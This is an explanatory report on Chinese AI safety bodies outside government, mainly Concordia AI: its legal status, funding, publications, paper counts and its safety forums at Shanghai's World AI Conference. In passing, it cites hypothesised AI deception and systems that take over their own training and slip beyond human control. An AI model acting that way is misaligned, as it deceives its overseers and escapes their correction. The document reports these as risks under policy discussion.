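# Chinese AI safety organisations outside government and the discussions they convene

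## What counts as outside government in Chinese AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing very large-scale harm, either through misuse, such as making a biological weapon, or because people lose the ability to direct, correct or shut it down. Since about 2020, a handful of Chinese organisations that are not ministries or regulators have brought scientists, companies, officials and foreigners together to discuss these dangers. The best known is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing (an organisation with a public-interest aim that may operate as a business). Others are university centres, state-funded laboratories, an industry alliance and, since February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a national network of existing institutes.

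Few of these organisations are "non-governmental" in the sense a British or American reader would expect. How independent each one is from the state depends on Chinese law, its funding and who directs it. Defining what they mean by "safety" is a separate difficulty.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone (*AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*, 2024) that policy documents and industry papers often leave the intended meaning unclear. Safety here concerns human control over AI, while security covers hacking and "content security", the control of what people can read online. For years senior Communist Party leaders called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*,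 Sheehan (2024) reads this phrase as referring to national security and sovereign control rather than the systems' technical behaviour.

The early rules support his view. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led this work, and the *anquan* evaluations it required of companies served mainly to stop politically sensitive content. Standards that the CAC released in March 2025 are more detailed but have the same priorities. According to Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), developers must guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they refresh monthly. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed an AI safety pledge in December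 2024 contributed to these standards. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two of them returned boilerplate about government policy. One question to three chatbots is weak evidence, but the text of the standards is enough to support Colville's argument.

Chinese talk of AI safety is not entirely about censorship. Ding thinks that regulators could reuse security tools, such as the registry of algorithms that opened in March 2022, for more advanced systems. Official documents have covered extreme risks unevenly. In February 2024, guidance from TC260, a committee of the national standards body, encouraged developers to consider "long-term risks" such as AI deception, but set no tests for them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) points out that the first draft of the more authoritative national standard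 left the passage out. Loss of control has since reappeared in a state standards roadmap, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines.

### Worried scientists before 2023

Concern about catastrophic risk developed alongside the content rules, but mostly among different people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it among technical experts to the late 2010s at the latest. The ministry think tank CAICT cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in a white paper on AI *anquan* that DigiChina translated in 2019. That same year, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led the drafting of a set of AI principles that included controllability. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's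 highest prize), began raising safety in public talks around 2020.

Gao Wen and his co-authors went furthest, in a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks. They argued that such a system might repeatedly improve its own design until an "intelligence explosion" left human ability far behind. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made this argument for years, but Sheehan finds it notable that it came from Gao, who directs a major state laboratory, sits on high-level advisory bodies and is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Gao still described AGI as a distant possibility.

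Policy documents reflected a little of this. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, issued six ethical norms for AI, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms came from a single ministry and were not legally binding. Funding for safety research was even scarcer. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who worked on making AI models' internal decisions understandable, told Sixth Tone at the start of 2024 that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety research, partly because he could not fund more. He added that researchers need to know such work "won't hold their careers back".

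### What the law allows

Anyone founding an AI safety group in China must first choose a legal form. The official category for non-profits is the "social organisation", which covers membership associations, service organisations set up with non-state assets, and foundations. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) counts about 878,700 of them at the end of 2024. Many, especially associations and foundations, were created by government agencies or remain close to them.

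The obstacle to registering an association is the need for a sponsor. Under Articles 3 and 9 of the State Council's *Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2016), founders needed the consent of a supervising agency in their field before they could apply to the civil affairs authorities. Some local governments have waived this step for certain groups, and a 2018 draft regulation would have let science and technology organisations register directly. The draft has stalled, and the civil affairs ministry's legislative agenda of June 2026 omits it. A revision of the association rules in March 2026 dealt with mergers, debts and closures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026). Lexis China's summary of the decision (2026) still refers to a "competent business authority", so the sponsor requirement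 evidently remains.

Few agencies want to sponsor a group they don't know, because the sponsor takes on responsibility for it. ICNL's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024) estimates that perhaps one-third to two-thirds of grassroots non-profits cannot register as non-profits. Many register as companies instead, because a company needs no sponsor and the procedure is simple. Others attach themselves to a university or another legal entity. "Social enterprise" is not one of the three kinds of social organisation, so an organisation that uses the label may well be registered as an ordinary business.

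Whether an organisation registers as a non-profit or a company affects how it can raise money. A registered non-profit can apply for charitable status and, after one year, for permission to raise funds from the public. In return it must, in the words of the amended Charity Law, follow the leadership of the Communist Party, and it must report any cooperation with overseas organisations each year. *Ten Years After the Charity Law* puts the number of charitable organisations at just over 15,000, under 2 per cent of registered NGOs. A company doesn't need a sponsor, but it cannot raise funds from the public and loses most foreign grants.

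That last restriction comes from the law on overseas NGOs, in force since January 2017, which put foreign non-profits under the Ministry of Public Security, in effect the police. A foreign foundation can lawfully take one of two routes. The first is to open an office, which requires a Chinese government sponsor and police registration. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) describes both requirements as still in place. The second is to file for a "temporary activity" of up to a year with a Chinese partner, which may be a government agency, a public university or a registered social organisation. Businesses are not on the list, and ICNL concludes that groups registered as businesses are ineligible for foreign NGO money. A foreign foundation that wants to pay for an AI safety workshop in Beijing therefore has good reason to approach a university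 first.

The police have enforced the Overseas NGO Law more flexibly than many people feared. *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* finds heavier paperwork and slower, informal changes in how everyone behaves, but no immediate exodus of foreign groups. By July 2022 the authorities had registered 611 foreign offices and recorded 4,273 temporary activities. About half of the activities since 2018 were in education.

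The limits on speech are harder to define, because they depend more on official discretion than on statute. Groups that work on labour rights, legal aid or religion risk closure, and the authorities have jailed activists. ICNL does not include AI safety in its list of sensitive fields, and no formal rules forbid non-profits from lobbying. The lobbying methods that ICNL records include inviting policymakers to meetings, supporting policy research and placing articles in the media. Concordia AI and the university centres broadly work this way. A group that keeps to these methods and avoids embarrassing officials has some room to speak, but publicly attacking a ministry's AI policy would be risky.

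### From private body to ministry

A body's independence is easier to judge from four facts than from its name: who funds it, who appoints its leaders, whose consent it needs to exist, and whether it can issue binding rules. The table runs from the most private body to the regulator. Most of its information on government ties comes from Elmgren and Guest, who reviewed Chinese and English sources on each institution except Concordia AI.

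| Body | Ties to the state | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Private social enterprise; works with state bodies on particular projects | Convenes, publishes and advises |
| Two Tsinghua centres: the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Parts of a public university; Xue Lan leads the first, Fu Ying the second | Policy research, conferences, unofficial talks with foreigners |
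| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Money from the Beijing city government and the science ministry | Trains and tests large models; hosts a leading AI conference |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Wholly or mainly state-funded | Builds models and safety tests; writes policy papers |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Tests models; runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance |
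| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The regulator | Reviews generative AI products before public release |

The organisations in the middle of the table are hard to classify. A Chinese public university is a "public institution", a body that the government generally founds and staffs. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are usually Party officials. Professors there fall somewhere between civil servants carrying out a minister's orders and private citizens with grants.

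An organisation can also be more independent of government and still have better access to its leaders. BAAI is funded directly by government, but a small centre at Tsinghua may have better access because Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Sheehan observes that academics have more influence in Chinese policy debates than in American ones, where company executives dominate; academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Bodies lower in the table have more authority and less freedom to disagree, but a well-connected scholar can have considerable authority without a government post.

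Titles can also make a body look more official than it is. In June 2024 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Elmgren and Guest doubted its importance inside China because its website existed only in English and it lacked close ties to the government. Conversely, CAICT, which belongs to a ministry, manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, although the alliance sounds like a trade body and has private companies among its members. Being non-governmental is therefore a matter of degree, and when someone claims that "Chinese civil society" holds some view on AI, it helps to check who funds the body in question.

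### What a convening organisation does

A convening organisation is one whose main work is to bring others together, set the agenda, choose the guests and summarise what was said. It cannot pass a rule or stop a company from releasing a model, so any influence it has must come from these smaller decisions.

In June 2023 BAAI devoted a full day of its annual conference to the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) and brought prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists together to discuss them. Seeing such people on stage probably did more to reassure young researchers who shared Fu Jie's worry about careers than another paper would have.

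The 2021 norm that AI should stay "under human control" reappeared almost word for word in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023. This suggests that a phrase can pass from an expert committee to the top leadership, although matching words do not prove that one text caused the other. That committee also belonged to a ministry, so a convener outside government would need better evidence than this to claim credit for official wording.

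Translation matters more here than in most fields because *anquan* can mean "safety", "security" or both. The translator's choice can make a speaker sound like a worried scientist or a censor. Colville criticises Western analysts partly for being too quick to assume that speakers are worried scientists.

The least visible of these powers may be writing the record that others rely on. Elmgren and Guest mapped Chinese institutions partly by searching a short list of English-language sources, including Concordia AI's publications. Sixth Tone relied on a Concordia AI report for its account of city-level policies and the lack of state investment in safety research. Both choices were reasonable, since few others publish on this material in English. But a claim that appears in several English sources may come from a single organisation, which also has an interest in Chinese AI safety looking active.

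Individuals matter as much as organisations. Singer and colleagues describe Yao, Xue and Fu as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their time and reputation to promote ideas they have no power to enact. Conveners give them an audience. A sceptic might say that officials tolerate the meetings because they already want a seat in international discussions, so conveners follow policy rather than shape it. The same meeting could do both, and attendance lists alone are not enough to tell whether it shaped policy or followed it.

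### The events of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese academics and industry figures, including Zeng Yi, signed it alongside more than a hundred leading scientists and thinkers from around the world. Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, and told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. Signing took little effort and bound nobody, but the Chinese signatures made it harder to claim that only people in the West had such fears.

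Governments took up the subject that November at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain hosted a summit mainly about the risks of frontier AI. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, attended. China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Sheehan cautions that Beijing may also have signed because Chinese officials have repeatedly feared exclusion from the bodies that write international rules.

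At the same summit Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, help to write standards and cooperate with foreign counterparts. Japan, Singapore and others followed. China did not, so foreign governments had no obvious office in Beijing to contact. As late as October 2024 Elmgren and Guest could only suggest five promising counterparts: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, TC260 and the Tsinghua governance institute. Each did part of a safety institute's work, but none could speak for China.

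## How Concordia AI was founded and is run

Concordia AI was not among those five, and no ministry, university or city government backs it. Its founder, Brian Tse, came to AI safety from investment banking at J.P. Morgan. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography from a Singapore government conference on AI, lists some of his other posts. He was a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies set up to discuss good practice, and sat on the programme committees of AI safety workshops at three academic conferences. He was also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford.

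GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists Tse as founder and chief executive of "Concordia Consulting", the organisation's earlier name. His published biographies omit the founding year. A Concordia research analyst was giving talks on Chinese work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) by February 2022, so the organisation existed by then.

Concordia AI published the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, in 2023 under its present English name and the Chinese name 安远AI (Anyuan AI). GovAI's page still had the old name in 2026. The character 安 begins *anquan* ("safety" or "security") and 远 means "far", so a Chinese reader would see a hint of safety that the English name lacks.

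Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) calls the organisation a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. The description does not name the certifying body. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls Concordia AI a "startup". Neither label establishes how it is registered, since "social enterprise" is not a legal category of non-profit in China. The old name and the consulting income described below are consistent with it being a company, but that is an inference.

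Information on staff and offices is also limited. Concordia AI says it is based in Beijing, and its 2024 description of itself gives no headcount and mentions no second office. Few names appear on the English publications. Tse, Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou wrote the 2024 report. Gabriel Wagner signed all eight of the bylined newsletter posts between late May and the end of October 2026, five of them with Erik Lindblad. Staff who work mainly in Chinese or on technical projects may never appear in an English byline, so these five people are a minimum count of the staff.

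The backgrounds of Ng and Zhou suit an organisation that explains two countries to each other. Ng was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, according to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She then worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a leading scholar of relations with the United States. AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng* adds that she was a writer for the international scientific report on advanced AI, which 30 countries support. Zhou researched Chinese technology and data rules at the Beijing office of the US-China Business Council and wrote his master's thesis at Tsinghua on China–US relations, according to DigiChina's *Jason Zhou*. Tse and Ng still represented Concordia AI publicly in November 2026, when Maxwell (2026) reported on their recent visit to OpenAI in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced*.

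### Starting with translation

Tse wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the 2018 statement in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI first. He also advised several writers on AI about publishing in China, and co-edited *Global Perspective on AI Governance* (《全球视野下的人工智能治理》) for Tongji University Press.

Translation was a sensible place for a newcomer to begin because it is cheap and needs no sponsoring agency. It also gives an unknown person a reason to write to well-known people, since a foreign author wants Chinese readers and a Chinese professor may want an early look at what foreign laboratories are arguing about. A book needs a licensed publisher in China, but a university press could fill that role. The translator also chooses the Chinese words for new ideas such as alignment.

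In an answer to the online question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, a Concordia employee described the organisation's lecture series as the first on AI alignment in China. The speakers were Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian Christian and Jacob Steinhardt, all prominent in Western discussion of alignment. Concordia translated some alignment texts into Chinese to advertise the lectures.

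Concordia AI was meeting an existing Chinese interest in Western writing on AI safety, though probably a small one. Chinese scientists had already started reading this literature, and the 2021 paper by Gao Wen and his colleagues summarised approaches to alignment from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A critic could still say that Concordia AI was importing a Western agenda, and the list of speakers gives that charge some support. Concordia AI later began translating Chinese experts' articles into English as well, and published them on a website.

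By May 2024 Concordia AI was doing much more than translation. It listed three aims, which were advising on safety and governance in China, building up the technical field there and promoting international cooperation. It had organised what it called China's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment, co-written a report on the responsible release of open models, and co-hosted the full day on AI risk at BAAI's June 2023 conference. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had chosen it as "deputy chief expert" of its safety governance committee. The title carries no regulatory power, but it gave a private group a regular place among companies and officials.

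### Who pays

In the 2024 report's conflict-of-interest notice, Concordia AI states that it is "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group", almost the same wording as in the newsletter's first issue. It also discloses that it has received consulting fees from "various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore", and says that none of these dealings were related to the report.

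The notice discloses more than many small organisations do, but it does not name the companies or give amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether the fees pay for a few salaries or for most of the budget. It also does not mention foundations or private donors, who may or may not have given money. The sentence about government money describes past income and does not set a rule about what Concordia AI would turn down.

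Outsiders have tended to call Concordia AI simply "independent", as the host Wendell Wallach did in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast. On the available evidence, that is fair as far as state funding goes, but it describes the organisation's working conditions less well. Concordia AI can refuse all government funding and still need state-linked institutions to give it a platform. BAAI, its partner for the 2023 forum, is publicly funded, and the industry alliance answers to a ministry's think tank.

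The scarcity of other funding helps explain why consulting is a source of income. Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, on 5 October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cited his essay alongside national figures on giving. Social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, about 77 per cent from companies and about 22 per cent from individuals. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, just under a tenth of the total.

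These totals don't show whether Corvino is right, because nobody has separated out the money for AI safety. One thousandth of the money for scientific research would be 14.6 million yuan, enough to run a small institute for a year, but the figures don't show that AI safety receives even this much. Corvino's explanation is at least consistent with the law on overseas NGOs, which favours established institutions. He points out that commercial providers of safety services depend on finding paying customers. Concordia AI has the same problem to the extent that it relies on consulting income, and its freedom to criticise depends partly on who its customers are.

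Proposals to spend more on safety have mostly concerned the budgets of AI companies rather than those of outside groups such as Concordia AI. In 2024, Concordia AI found that several well-known figures now supported a minimum share for safety, an idea almost absent from earlier Chinese discussion. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, the Tsinghua dean Zhang Ya-Qin and BAAI's founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang had all suggested that companies commit between 10 and 20 per cent of their staff or funds to it. A draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed tax credits for developers that do safety work. These measures would help safety teams inside companies, but none would pay outsiders to check those teams' work.

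Concordia AI took up the subject itself ten days after Corvino's essay. Brief #30 of its *AI Safety in China*, dated 15 October 2026, lists "AI safety funding" among its topics, below a lead item on talks between China and the United States.

### The newsletter and the reports

Concordia AI regularly reaches foreigners through its newsletter, also called *AI Safety in China*. In May 2024 it counted more than 700 subscribers from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media. That readership is small by most standards, but it is made up of people who write about China or negotiate with it. The newsletter began as a fortnightly but has not always kept to that schedule. One issue in 2025 covered three months, while four briefs came out between 10 September and 29 October 2026.

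Many items in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* begin with a short background, then give the content of the speech, paper or policy, and end with a paragraph headed "Implications". This format is useful because it separates the summary from the editors' own views. In issue #4, the item on a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in autumn 2023 ends by calling a fixed share of research funds for safety "a powerful proposal", and adds that the standing of the Chinese conveners will strengthen its appeal in China.

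The *State of AI Safety in China* reports are longer and appear less often. The first came out in October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, and Tse gave it to other participants there. Concordia AI also briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute. Few foreign delegates could have read the Chinese documents themselves, so a survey in English could easily have shaped their first impressions.

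The edition of 14 May 2024 has 107 slides on research, international and domestic policy, company practice, expert views and public opinion. Ng based a talk to AI researchers on it that October. In the talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) arranged Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulations down to softer and voluntary measures, which helps a foreign audience distinguish slogans from laws. The 2026 edition followed on 14 July with an interactive website. The slides, talks, podcasts and private briefings present the same material to quite different audiences.

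The 2024 report also acknowledges the ambiguity of *anquan*, and uses "AI safety/security" where the Chinese phrase could mean either. It covers cyberattacks and biological weapons that someone might build with a model's help, but excludes military AI and the protection of models and data from theft. The double wording gives hasty Western readers a chance to notice the ambiguity, though it does not fully answer Colville's complaint about them.

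### Counting papers

Concordia AI's counts of research papers are the easiest of its figures for other writers to quote. For the 2024 edition, it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. A paper qualified only if it dealt with frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. The staff sorted the papers by subject, including alignment, robustness (whether a model withstands attack or unusual input), wider dangers such as scientific misuse, and the monitoring of models, which includes testing them and interpreting their internal workings.

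To find the research groups, Concordia AI took the last two or three names on each paper as its "anchor authors", since senior researchers are usually listed last. A group counted as "key" if at least one member was an anchor author on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 in 2023 under a looser standard. Concordia AI dropped five groups from the 2023 list, merged two at Tsinghua into one and added four. The total fell because the standard was stricter, so the two lists can't be used to judge whether the field shrank.

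| Period | Papers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly April to October 2023 | 6 | Average over seven months |
| The six months before the May 2024 report | Nearly 15 | Average over six months |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month |

The two later numbers come from the July 2026 edition, as reported by EconoTimes. The four numbers together don't establish that output has grown more than ninefold in three years, because preprints bunch around the deadlines of large conferences. A single month may therefore be well above or below its neighbours, while an average smooths this out. Comparisons within one edition are safer. Output more than doubled between the two periods in the 2024 report. In the 2026 report, it was almost 60 per cent higher in April 2026 than in June 2025, though some of that increase may be noise because the comparison covers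 only two months.

Even with identical rules, the filter would include more papers each year, because a paper must concern large models to count and researchers who once worked on small models have moved to large ones. Some of the increase may therefore be ordinary language-model research that would not have been counted in 2023. The reports' headline counts also don't show safety papers as a share of all Chinese work on large models. If that work grew fourfold over the same period, a fourfold rise in safety papers would leave their share unchanged.

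The same filter affects the report's conclusion about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Concordia AI found little interpretability research in China, but acknowledged that much of this research uses models too small for its dataset. Chinese researchers may therefore be doing much more of it than Concordia AI counted.

"Chinese" is also a broad category here. One of the 11 groups is Microsoft Research Asia, the Asian arm of an American company. Researchers in the United States did the relevant work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Including both is defensible if the question is which institutions with a base or parent in China produce safety research, but it matters more if the question is how many people inside China would be available to advise a ministry.

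By July 2026 the list had grown to 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had contributed to about one paper in ten. If the threshold stayed at three papers, the number of groups would have risen almost automatically with the number of papers. The share at universities is more informative. It fits Corvino's view that safety work happens where there are already salaries. EconoTimes rightly notes that a count of papers cannot measure full-time jobs elsewhere.

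None of this measures quality. Concordia AI tries to assess it in the 2024 report by checking whether anchor authors had won or been finalists for best-paper awards at major conferences, or appeared in a Stanford list of the most-cited scientists in their fields. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one such person. Concordia AI infers that their safety research is likely to be good, but admits that the measures are incomplete and out of date. The inference is weak because someone who won an award for machine translation may have little to contribute on detecting deception in a model.

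### A narrator with a stake

Concordia AI writes the most detailed running account in English of AI safety in China, and it also gives advice, hosts meetings and builds tests for models in that field. In the 2024 notice, it defends this by saying that taking part "places us in a unique position to understand and analyze" the subject.

Concordia AI held its own forum at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and its staff were in the hall for the premier's opening speech. Its *Special Edition* on the conference drew on their attendance and reported that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private. An analyst working from documents in Washington would otherwise have missed this, but has no easy way to check it or to learn what the officials replied.

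Taking part in events also leaves Concordia AI less time for reporting. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) attributes the issue's lateness partly to the organisation's participation in the Paris AI summit. The issue also covers the summit, including the launch there of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

The greater difficulty is that Tse is arguing for a position. In *Op-Ed*, an extract from his *Time* article, he attacks the belief that China doesn't care about AI safety and that America therefore need not care either. The article's title states that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States must do the same. The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported that, at a forum on AI and the Global South, he praised China's speed in regulating AI and suggested that other countries could learn from its experience. He may well be right on both counts, but evidence that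 Chinese safety work is growing helps his argument, and his own organisation collects much of it.

A long interview with Tse led the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* to conclude that, to a first approximation, the American and Chinese AI worlds are "similarly structured communities" with familiar goals, though this is a broad conclusion to draw from one guest.

The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's report criticises Chinese companies, even though some may be its clients, which suggests that the organisation is not simply promoting Chinese AI safety. It says that three developers which had recently described their safety measures appeared to have done little about frontier risks. Concordia AI found no safety benchmark in DeepSeek's technical paper, and no published research behind Zhipu AI's talk of "superalignment", the control of systems more capable than people. It called Ant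 Group's claim that nearly 20 per cent of its large-model team worked on ethics hard to verify. It was also blunt about industry associations, writing that their new committees, one of which it sits on, dealt mainly with content and data security.

Concordia AI was also careful with evidence that supported its case. In a Chinese news outlet's poll in March 2024, 63 per cent of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to loss of control. Concordia AI warned that more than two-thirds of the sample was under 35 and that the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear.

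The optimism is clearer in the interpretation of weak evidence. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which summarises the 2023 report, acknowledged that Chinese standards were mostly about security and robustness, but took one reference to alignment in a document from the main standards body as a sign of "growing attention towards frontier capabilities". That may be right, but the reference could also mean only that a drafter had been reading foreign papers.

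Concordia AI depends on officials, state-funded laboratories and companies continuing to accept its invitations, so it has reasons to leave some things out of its reports. Readers would not know about such omissions, which are harder to detect than optimism. The best check is for someone else to go through the same material. China AI Bulletin, another English-language newsletter, now monitors government filings, standards and laboratory releases directly, and also follows Chinese safety papers. Readers can compare the two when they report the same document, but they usually still have to rely on Concordia AI's account of the closed meetings it organises.

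## The safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference

Concordia AI, which also holds closed meetings, held a public forum on AI safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's biggest AI gathering, in July 2024, 2025 and 2026. WAIC began in Shanghai in 2018 and is largely a trade fair. In 2026 the exhibition passed 100,000 square metres for the first time, according to Renmin University of China (2026), and more than 1,100 companies took part. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports over 400,000 visits, and tickets reportedly resold for more than 1,000 yuan.

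### A private host on a state programme

An organising committee runs WAIC with the backing of several ministries and the Shanghai government. The division of labour is clearest at the most official sessions, such as the 2026 Science Frontiers forum. Long Yun and Wang Chun (2026), in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, list the science ministry as the forum's "guiding unit", the WAIC committee as its host, and Shanghai AI Laboratory as the organiser that did the work.

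The conference's forums differ in rank. The Main Forum is at the top and is in effect an extension of the opening ceremony, as Concordia AI explains in its 2025 special edition. Ranked below it that year were two plenary sessions, then more than 100 smaller forums, including Concordia AI's. The 2026 conference had 158 forums in all, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

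Concordia AI, a small private body, can bring the organisers foreign scientists, though not a ministry's support. Shanghai clearly values such guests, since Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of the Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal among the conference's achievements. Concordia AI already knew many such people through its translations and lectures. In return it gets a place on the official programme and, in 2024 at least, a city official to open the meeting. This exchange is an inference from who attended, but it would explain why both sides keep taking part.

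### July 2024: four themes and several arguments

Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the forum on 5 July 2024. He cited the Bletchley Declaration and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, and said that Shanghai would explore ways of testing large models. The forum then covered safety research, safety testing, policy guidance and international cooperation. Concordia AI's staff chose the guests and also chose the questions, since they moderated all five discussions.

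Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, opened the research session with the interim findings of the international scientific report on advanced AI. He said that current techniques do too little to reduce the risks and called for risk thresholds and early warning. Gao Wen and Zhang Ya-Qin discussed the dangers of AGI, which for Zhang included loss of control and threats to human existence. In the roundtable that followed, Dawn Song of Berkeley joined researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models and sent the head of its large-model safety team. According to Concordia AI's account, the panellists agreed that existing alignment methods cannot ensure that models are safe.

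In the testing session, Chris Meserole advised testers to measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what someone could already do with, say, a web search. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which leading American AI companies set up to share safety practices. Wei Kai of CAICT argued that outside testers provide a public good and can lower companies' safety costs. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory thought that understanding of large models' risks was still limited and that evaluation needed more rigorous methods.

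The speakers differed on several points, including how much to spend on safety, although Concordia AI's write-up stresses consensus. Zhang Ya-Qin suggested 10 per cent of AI research and development spending, while Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one-third. Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a "45-degree law", under which capability and safety should advance at roughly the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. An auditor could check the two spending shares, but the 45-degree law is hard to use as a target until someone defines a common unit for capability and safety.

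The speakers also disagreed about whether AI governance should be based on risk. Bengio wanted governments to act when a model crosses a set threshold. Zhang Linghan, a law professor and member of the UN's advisory body on AI, described the limits of a risk-based approach and said that China was pursuing one based on values. She argued that China, as a "leading follower", needs both rules that help its technology develop and a reasonable system of legal responsibility. The French speaker, Gaël Varoquaux, listed different harms, none of them catastrophic in Bengio's sense, including misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and the concentration of power in the AI industry.

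Speakers disagreed about what should come first in international cooperation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for "safety in parallel", in which experts in China and the United States compare good practice before their leaders attempt an agreement. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, preferred to start with a framework convention, a treaty of general principles to which governments add detailed protocols later. Zeng Yi wanted a central AI office at the UN. Sheehan's plan is easier to start because it requires less of governments, but Cass-Beggs warned that people were probably underestimating the pace of AI development. If he is right, there may be too little time to begin with experts and work up to an agreement between leaders.

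Concordia AI reported no joint statement from the day. It posted the recordings on YouTube, so readers can check its summary against the speeches.

### July 2025: safety moves up the programme

The special edition on the 2025 conference gives Concordia AI's own forum only a few lines. It names none of the speakers and refers readers to a short Chinese summary on the messaging service WeChat. Most of the issue covers the rest of the conference, where safety had become more prominent. The conference held its first plenary explicitly about safety, organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance, only one more than the year before.

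Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned in his Main Forum speech that AI systems that take charge of their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including ones on emergency response and on mutual recognition of safety tests between countries. Concordia AI pointed out that the plan came out under WAIC's name instead of the central government's, and that no ministry was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

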